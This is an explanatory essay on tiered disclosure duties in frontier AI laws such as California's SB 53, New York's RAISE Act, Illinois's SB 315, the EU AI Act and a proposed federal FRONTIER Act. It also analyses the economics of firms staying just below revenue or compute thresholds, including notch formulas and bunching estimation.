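# Tiered disclosure duties and the incentive to stay outside the regulated tier

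## What tiered disclosure duties are and whom the AI laws cover

A tiered disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report information that applies only, or more heavily, to parties or products on one side of a defined line. Several governments now use such duties for advanced artificial intelligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

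Suppose two developers have each trained a similar general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. In the last calendar year, one had gross revenues of $490 million and the other $510 million. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both must publish a transparency report when they release the model. The report can be short, giving the developer's website, a public contact method, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Both must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

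The $510 million developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on ten topics that include how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it secures unreleased model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and how it manages risk from its own internal use of the model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the Office a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report concerns.

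California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from the larger developer. The $490 million developer also has duties, but the Act sets no civil penalty for violating them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that employees can still sue over retaliation.

So a 4% difference in revenue separates a one-page notice from a standing compliance programme backed by fines. The statute counts the combined gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates, whether or not they come from AI. A large retailer that trained one such model would therefore land in the heavier tier at once, while a laboratory with billions from investors and few sales would stay in the lighter one.

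### The terms

A tiered duty's trigger is the quantity or status that determines who falls under it, and the threshold is the value of the trigger at which the duty begins. SB 53 has two triggers, training compute and annual gross revenue. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the revenue threshold is $500 million. A company that passes the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that passes both is a "large frontier developer".

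Avoidance means lawfully changing size, structure, product or business to stay outside the tier. The $510 million developer could have put off a big contract until January, or stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations. Evasion means staying outside the tier by misreporting or hiding what the law counts, for instance by leaving a reinforcement-learning run out of the compute total.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity or risk that a duty reaches, which can differ greatly from the share of firms it binds. If three of thirty developers do 90% of all large-scale training, a duty that binds only those three applies to 10% of developers but covers 90% of the training.

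Who is covered can also change through drift, when growth or technical progress carries developers over a fixed threshold without any attempt to avoid coverage. The projections in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* show the number of models above 10^26 operations growing from a handful when the firm wrote to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

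Legislators can base a tier on a product, a firm or a relationship. A product tier depends on what the firm makes. In the European Union, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations normally has extra duties, whatever the provider's size. A firm tier depends on the firm's size, usually measured by revenue, headcount or assets. A relationship tier depends on a firm's dealings with someone else, most often the government. For example, a company that takes certain US Defense Department contracts must meet cybersecurity certification rules that do not apply to a competitor with identical systems and only private customers.

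A company can stay out of a product tier by making a smaller model, a firm tier by staying small, and a contractor tier by turning the customer away. SB 53 combines a product test with a firm test, and a developer must meet both to fall in the heavier tier. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a developer can no longer avoid the product test once it begins a qualifying training run. The firm test depends on revenue and resets each calendar year, so a developer can still leave the heavier tier if its revenue falls enough.

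Lawmakers tier disclosure duties to concentrate them on firms whose products could do the most harm and to spare firms for which compliance would cost more than the information is worth. California's legislature said in the findings of SB 53 that it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### The laws now on the books

The 10^26 figure is older than SB 53. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it as a trigger for reports to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that required safeguards, shutdown capability and outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

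Three American states and the European Union now have tiered laws for developers of the largest models. Developers in the upper tier must also meet the lower-tier duties listed in the table.

| Law | Trigger and threshold | Lower-tier duties | Additional upper-tier duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Lower: training compute above 10^26 operations. Upper: also gross revenue above $500 million, with affiliates, in the previous calendar year | Short transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation | Published framework; risk assessments in transparency reports; regular summaries on internal use; anonymous reporting channel | $1 million per violation, upper tier only | 1 January 2026 |
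| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | As in California | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about catastrophic risk | Published framework; risk assessments in transparency reports; regular summaries on internal use; registration, with a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, upper tier only | 1 January 2027 |
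| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation | California's upper-tier duties, plus registration, fees and a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, upper tier only | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Lower: any general-purpose AI model. Upper: "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | Notice to the European Commission; model evaluations; risk assessment and mitigation; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both tiers | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

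The state laws share most of their definitions. They treat a risk as catastrophic if it is material, if a developer could foresee it, and if a frontier model could play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of the developer or user.

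Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states. Crowell & Moring go further and read the laws as binding any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are available to users in those states. But a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law, regardless of its revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

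New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold from California's. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that the version signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered certain models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train another, often smaller one. The 2026 amendment replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also removed the distillation clause. The amended definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refer only to the compute used in training and later modification,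 so making a distilled model no longer brings a developer under the law if the model stays below 10^26 operations.

New York's law requires more than California's in other respects. A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that identifies its owners, and it must renew the statement every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list should be of some use in checking whom the law covers, and California's statute provides for no such list. New York exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI.

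Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer that newly qualifies as large 90 days before the audit duty begins, or until 1 January 2028 if that is later. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The registration duty begins in 2027 and the framework duty in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date, which suggests that it applies from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

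The EU law differs because its trigger does not depend on revenue. The developers with $490 million and $510 million would have identical duties there, and so would a start-up with no sales, if each put a model of that size on the European market. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

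The laws also differ in who may change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then require further legislation. For now, only the lighter tier covers a small developer of a very large model, and no tier covers a developer of a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

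### How SB 53's revenue line rose

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue threshold. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and it allowed the Attorney General to redefine the term by regulation from 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a 16 July hearing, set out amendments that added a second test, $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The amendments also made the bill stricter for the developers it still covered, adding annual third-party audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats.

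By early September the revenue threshold was $500 million. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed that change among many that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it.

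The audits were dropped at the same time, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Instead of publishing their assessments of risk from internal use, developers would send confidential summaries to the state. Employees kept their whistleblower protection, but contractors lost theirs. The definition of an incident also narrowed. In the July version, unauthorised access to a model's weights counted by itself, whereas under the enacted text it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

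Some of the changes made the law stricter for developers. The July text defined catastrophic risk by harm to more than 100 people, and the enacted law by harm to more than 50. The enacted law also gives basic duties to developers below the revenue threshold. Under the July amendments, a developer with $60 million in revenue would have had no duties, however large its model, because every duty applied only to large developers. Under the enacted law, it must produce the short transparency report and the incident reports. The changes helped a developer with $490 million in revenue the most, since it would have had the full set of duties under the July threshold and now has only the basic ones.

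The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Two federal proposals would define the regulated tiers differently and displace at least part of the state laws. The more developed one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It has three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it.

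The lowest tier covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The middle tier, again called "large frontier developer", covers those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register. For "very large" developers, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. They would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether their safeguards are adequate and report to the government at least every six months.

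The $20 million difference between the two developers would not matter under this bill. Both have far more than $50 million in revenue, so each would be "large" if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The bill would also cover a well-funded laboratory with modest sales, which California's test leaves in the lighter tier. A laboratory with no product would still fall outside the middle tier, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended the choice, saying that a test tied to research and development spending focuses the law on a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups.

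The bill is stricter than the state laws on the lowest tier because its civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation with each day counted separately, would apply to every frontier developer. It would also count unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody came to harm. However, the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could lower the compute threshold to cover them.

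According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the bill's targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, with no later action as of September. It will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027.

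The other proposal comes from Anthropic, a company that it would regulate. On 16 October 2026 Politico published details of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess laboratories and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would override some state AI laws.

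The draft bill's triggers are less certain. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had promoted since June. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) reports that the framework would cover a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The article lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the five companies that meet both conditions. The compute threshold would be a tenth of the states' figure, and the revenue test would count only income from AI. But the spokesperson's statement does not establish that the draft bill contains the same numbers, so they are best read as Anthropic's stated position in June.

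The people Anthropic might have expected to welcome the draft criticized it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Within days, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

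## How strong the incentive to stay outside is

The laws described so far all ask less of some developers than of others. The economic argument for doing so rests on fixed costs, the costs of compliance that do not depend on a firm's size. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, writes the cost of a rule as

total cost = FC + f(size),

where FC is the fixed part and f(size) is the part that grows with the business. Per dollar of business, the fixed part comes to FC/size, which shrinks as the firm grows. A company selling securities has to prepare much the same disclosure document whether it is raising $1 million or $100 million. It must also work out what the rule means and whether it applies, and that costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

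Bradford argues that the benefits of regulating a firm generally rise in proportion to its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disclosure duty costs each firm $2 million a year plus $1 per $1,000 of revenue, and brings the public $5 of benefit per $1,000 of revenue. The net gain is $4 per $1,000 of revenue, minus the $2 million, so the benefits exceed the costs only for firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

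Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, reached a similar view using a formal model in which regulators tax harmful activity and collecting the tax costs both sides money. They found that if compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than uniform rules would, without making anyone worse off. Bradford is more cautious about exemptions in practice. Bradford finds the case for them ambiguous after accounting for factors such as the cost of drawing and policing a size line and the many regulations small firms face at once.

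For AI, much depends on whether the public benefit of disclosure grows with revenue. Revenue is some guide to how widely people use a model. But a developer with $50 million in revenue might train a model as dangerous as one from a company with $5 billion, and the public would then gain about as much from learning about either model's risks.

### What exemptions do to the harm

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, warns that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. A study by Becker and Henderson, which Kaplow cites, suggests that American air-quality rules made the air worse by shifting production to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited. Small firms also often have too little money to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less.

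In Kaplow's model, firms differ in efficiency, and the regulator can see each firm's output but not its efficiency. (Kaplow notes that Brock and Evans assumed the regulator could see firms' types, which greatly changes the analysis.) Every unit of output harms outsiders. Regulation reduces the harm per unit without eliminating it, and costs the firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. It applies only to firms that produce more than a threshold quantity.

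Each firm compares the most it can earn under regulation with the most it can earn while exempt. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and accept regulation. Firms of middling efficiency produce exactly the threshold quantity. The least efficient firms would produce less than that anyway, so their output doesn't change. No firm produces just above the threshold, because it would pay the whole fixed cost for a little extra output.

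In this model, a firm that shrinks to escape regulation may either reduce or increase the total harm it does. If a regulated firm making 100 units that each do $2 of harm drops to 60 exempt units that each do $3, total harm falls from $200 to $180. If each exempt unit did $4 of harm, the total would rise to $240. The firm's own costs and profits cancel out of the comparison because a firm on the point of switching earns the same either way. The incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak, as in the first case, or too strong, as in the second.

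Kaplow also finds that a threshold can be the best one even if every large firm shrinks to it and the regulation never applies to anybody, because the lower output is itself a benefit. Higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold. The best threshold can be zero, however expensive compliance is, if unregulated output is so harmful that society is better off when small firms close than when they operate exempt.

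Kaplow also considers a government that can tax output at one rate for regulated firms and a higher rate for unregulated ones, each equal to the harm per unit. Regulation can then be voluntary. If the taxes are $2 and $3 per unit, a firm that makes 100 units saves $100 by opting in, and will do so if compliance costs less. Since the $100 is also the harm that regulation prevents, the firm makes the choice that a fully informed planner would make for it. Voluntary regulation works here only because firms that stay out pay the higher tax. Governments seldom have such taxes, as Kaplow acknowledges, and nobody could confidently set one for a small chance of a catastrophe.

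The economic model fits AI disclosure laws imperfectly. It assumes that harm is proportional to output, so firms do less harm when they shrink. But a developer that delays a contract until January to keep its revenue under $500 million still provides the same AI model to nearly the same users, so the public loses the disclosure and gets nothing in return. A developer that stops a training run early may at least end up with a less dangerous AI model.

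### How far above the line avoidance reaches

*Regulation and small business*, a survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, points out that tiering can raise the net benefit of regulation and still discourage small firms from growing. The number of firms it discourages depends on the size of the notch, which is the jump in total cost at the threshold.

Take a firm whose most profitable level of revenue is d above the threshold. Near that best level, profit is like the top of a hill, almost flat at the peak and steeper further away. A parabola approximates it well over short distances, so stopping at the threshold costs the firm about ½kd². The constant k measures how sharply profit falls away from the peak. (It is the second derivative of profit with respect to revenue, with the sign reversed.) Going over the line costs F, the yearly cost of complying. The firm therefore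 stays at the threshold if

½kd² < F, or d < √(2F/k).

The firms affected are those whose best revenue lies between the threshold and √(2F/k) above it.

Suppose that holding revenue $100 million below its best level costs a firm $10 million a year. With amounts in millions of dollars, ½ × k × 100² = 10, so k = 0.002.

| Yearly cost of compliance, F | How far above the line firms still prefer to stay at it |
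|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 million |
| $1 million | $32 million |
| $2.5 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | $100 million |

Quadrupling the cost from $2.5 million to $10 million doubles the range. Even a small F has some effect, because a developer loses almost no profit by keeping revenue slightly below its most profitable level. A developer whose most profitable revenue is $510 million would lose only $100,000 a year by stopping at $500 million.

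The estimated range depends on the square root of F, so an estimate of F that is ten times too high makes the range only about three times too wide. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in k, which is harder to estimate, and economists usually infer the response from the number of firms missing just above a real threshold.

The value of k also depends on how the firm keeps its revenue down. Turning customers away is expensive, but sending an invoice a few weeks late may cost almost nothing. If holding back $100 million in revenue cost $2.5 million instead of $10 million, k would be 0.0005, and a compliance cost of $2.5 million would affect firms up to $100 million above the line instead of $50 million.

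### What an AI developer would save

For an AI developer near the revenue line, F is only what the upper tier adds. It excludes the basic reports that smaller developers must also file and any safety work the developer would do anyway.

The easiest cost of entering the regulated tier to see is the staff time needed to write the framework and risk summaries and keep them up to date. SB 53 sets no particular standard for these disclosures, as the California Assembly analysis notes. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer can limit its costs by promising little.

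Illinois also requires an annual audit, in which the auditor must check the developer's compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The cost should rise with the level of assurance, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety claims, because a more demanding auditor accepts less without verification.

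Liability belongs in F as well, because a developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its published framework. The expected fine may be modest for a company that means to comply. For example, a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million penalty works out to $50,000 a year. The developer also gives up some secrecy, since rivals can read the framework. New York allows developers to redact trade secrets, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. None of the published estimates assigns a dollar value to lost secrecy.

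Lobbying hints at which requirements companies mind most. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite strong opposition from technology companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

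Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, appears to have a published cost estimate. For the RAISE Act, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require from one frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The models read the June 2025 draft, which still required regular outside audits, so today's law should take less work. The wide range also shows that the method involves a lot of guessing.

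Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), gives hourly wages that can be used to convert the hours into dollars. At $56.40 an hour, the blended rate in an official California assessment, 1,070 hours cost about $60,000. At $395 an hour, the article's market rate for front-end engineers, 2,810 hours cost about $1.1 million.

The same article describes a comparable duty proposed by the US Commerce Department, which would require quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Three trade associations called that much too low, and an executive at a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official estimates of this kind have a poor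 record. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another that overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Bradford points out that agencies have a political reason to underestimate the cost of their own rules and that regulated firms have a reason to exaggerate it.

The most detailed figures come from Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which it considered the heaviest then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion cost of building such a model. Compliance for a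 model trained with a hundredth of the compute would cost about €0.8 million. The cost therefore rises by some 70% when compute rises a hundredfold, which is close to the fixed cost in Bradford's formula. But that pattern comes largely from the analysis's assumptions that documentation costs stay constant and that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens internal evaluation by a third. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and the final Act differs from the draft.

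*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of how firms might sidestep the AI Act, repeats much larger estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The 17% figure comes from a study of the original proposal in which the Brussels think tank CEPS took part. CEPS (2021) complained that a paper by the Center for Data Innovation had misused the figure by treating it as an overhead on all AI spending. The 17% figure is a poor guide to the cost of publishing a safety framework.

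Most of these numbers are between $60,000 and $1.5 million. With the invented k of 0.002, an F of $1.5 million would affect developers up to about $39 million above the revenue line. If lost secrecy or audits raised F to $10 million, it would affect developers up to $100 million above the line.

### Whether a growing developer would hold back

A fast-growing developer would lose far more by staying outside the tier than the firm in the example would. Suppose its revenue was $450 million last year and is heading for $900 million this year. To stay at $500 million, it would have to forgo $400 million of revenue, which by the formula costs it $160 million. The parabola is unreliable that far from the peak, but the cost is far more than an F of $1 million or even $10 million. The formula also leaves out profit lost in later years, since customers turned away this year may sign with a rival and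 stay there.

Such a company will often skip the affected range. SB 53 uses revenue for a full calendar year, so a developer that grows from $300 million one year to $600 million the next never has annual revenue between $500 million and $550 million.

The developer might still adjust the timing of its sales. If it expected revenue of $505 million for the year, it could delay $5 million of sales until January and save a year of F at little cost, though it would be far over the threshold the next year anyway. A slow-growing company near $500 million could do this repeatedly and is more likely to limit its revenue permanently.

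Avoiding the compute threshold makes sense for even fewer developers. By The Future Society's figures, compliance costs less than 0.1% of the cost of building a model at 10^26 operations. That saving would not justify halving a training run planned at twice that amount, though a developer that planned to exceed the threshold by 2% might well trim its run to stay below it.

Some developers stay outside the upper tier without trying to, because they have no sales. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's laboratory. The tier may therefore still cover developers poorly even if the incentive to avoid it is weak.

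### Rewards for disclosing

Developers may also have reasons to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies that pass rigorous audits will have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries. Some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether, and audits could give them the data they need to cover it. Investors might also be more willing to fund a developer whose safety claims an outsider has checked.

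These are predictions, but something similar has happened in other industries. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The bureau tested electrical devices for a fee, which let makers of safe ones stand out. Many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without the right credentials.

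Rewards of this kind shrink the notch. If customers already demand a safety framework, the developer will write one whether or not the law requires it, so staying below the threshold saves only the costs the law adds. Suppose F is $10 million and the developer would spend $7.5 million of that anyway. The law then adds $2.5 million, and the affected range in the invented example falls from $100 million to $50 million.

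Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others signed the EU's code of practice, but this is weak evidence that developers would take on such duties willingly, because the AI Act binds them whether they sign or not. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the legislators behind the RAISE Act, took the signatures as proof that such safeguards were feasible and that claims to the contrary had always been a lie. The signatures do suggest that the companies expected to be able to comply. EU officials promised signatories simpler compliance and more legal certainty, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, but Meta still declined to sign.

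Economists have a more general reason to expect voluntary disclosure, known as the unravelling argument. Suppose four developers' safety is worth 90, 70, 50 and 30 to customers, on some scale. If none of them discloses, customers can only assume the average, 60, so the developer at 90 gains by disclosing. The average of the other three is 50, so the developer at 70 discloses too. That leaves an average of 40, and the developer at 50 follows. Customers can then infer that the one developer still silent is the least safe.

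The unravelling argument holds only if disclosure is a small burden. If disclosing is equivalent to losing 15 points, the first two developers still disclose, but the third keeps quiet because it would gain only 10 points in return. Dranove and Jin conclude from the empirical literature that unravelling often does not happen in practice.

It also depends on customers treating silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their errors. Buyers of frontier models get little feedback on catastrophic risk, since a model can be dangerous for years without causing a disaster.

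Customers must also be able to believe what developers disclose, and they must care about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that without outside checks, a careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one and spend less. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether it is reliable and keeps data private. But the risk that a stranger will use the same model to build a weapon falls mostly on other people, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a developer that has reduced that risk.

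A threshold weakens the argument further because it gives developers below it an innocent explanation for staying silent. A developer with $490 million in revenue that publishes no framework can truthfully tell customers that the law does not require one.

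## How avoidance is measured

The square-root formula predicts which firms would rather stop at a threshold, but it depends on two numbers, F and k, that outsiders can only guess. Economists often count firms near the threshold instead. If a rule makes firms hold back, there should be more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this excess bunching, and bunching estimation uses it to measure avoidance. Researchers have applied the method to securities filings, public contracts and payrolls.

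### Counting the missing firms

The analyst sorts firms into narrow revenue bands and counts the firms in each. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts, excluding the bands around the threshold, where the rule may have changed them. Extending the curve across the gap gives the number of firms expected in each excluded band without the rule. Finally, the analyst compares the excess of firms below the threshold with the shortage above it.

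Suppose a duty begins at $500 million in revenue and the curve predicts 100 firms in every $10 million band.

| Revenue | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480–490 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $490–500 million | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| $500–510 million | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| $510–520 million | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| $520–530 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The 60 excess firms equal the 40 and 20 missing firms combined, so the simplest explanation is that 60 firms held their revenue down. If they would otherwise have been spread evenly through their bands, 40 of them gave up an average of $5 million each in revenue and the other 20 an average of $15 million each, for a total of about $500 million.

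The width of the gap also gives a rough estimate of the cost of compliance. The gap ends $20 million above the line, so with the earlier invented k of 0.002, the annual cost is ½ × 0.002 × 20², or $0.4 million. But 60 firms remained between $500 million and $510 million, where the formula predicts none. Some may have been unable to control their revenue that closely, and others may not have known about the rule. An analyst who inferred the cost only from the number of firms that moved would wrongly take the firms that stayed as evidence that compliance is cheap.

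The pile and the gap are not always the same size. A larger gap may mean that some firms closed or left the market. A larger pile may mean that firms split in two, or that the curve is wrong. If the analyst leaves out too few bands when fitting the curve, the pile pulls the curve up and hides part of the excess, but leaving out too many makes the curve depend on firms that have little in common with those near the line.

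Researchers can use data from before the rule, where they exist, instead of a fitted curve. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, used such data to study California's carbon market, which exempts facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The distribution for 2013, after the market began, shows a cluster just below 25,000 tonnes that is absent in 2011. A formal test finds a break at the threshold in several later years and in none of the earlier ones. But when Oumarou kept only the firms that were already in the data in 2011, the cluster disappeared. Oumarou's explanation is that existing firms seldom replace their technology, while new firms can choose theirs with the threshold in mind. If so, a study of established firms alone would miss most of the avoidance.

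### France's 50-employee threshold

The best-known case is in France. In the years economists have studied most, a firm that reached 50 employees had to hold elections for a works council (a staff committee that the firm funds), set up a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties.

In *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) used French tax data for 1994 to 2000. Over the seven years combined, they counted 9,916 firms with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51.

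Unlike the counts in the invented example, these do not balance. Suppose that without the rule there would have been 7,600 firms at each of 48 and 49 employees, about as many as there were at 46, and that the number would have fallen evenly to 5,000 at 59. There would then be about 3,600 extra firms at 48 and 49, but about 32,000 missing between 50 and 59. Either the excess extends well below 48 employees, or something keeps the number of larger firms low well above the threshold.

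In Gourio and Roys's model, a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it passes 49 employees and a payroll tax every year it stays above that size. The one-off cost covers things like learning the rules and setting up the committees. A firm will wait before paying it, because the money would be lost if business turned down again.

To separate the one-off cost from the yearly cost, Gourio and Roys looked at firms that had once had more than 55 employees. These firms had already paid the one-off cost, so only a yearly cost would give them a reason to stay below 50 employees. Among all firms, 2.4 times as many had 49 employees as had 50, but the ratio was only 1.47 among firms that had once been larger. Gourio and Roys concluded that most of the cost was one-off. The best fit to the data was a one-off cost of about one year of an average employee's salary and a payroll tax of 0.04%.

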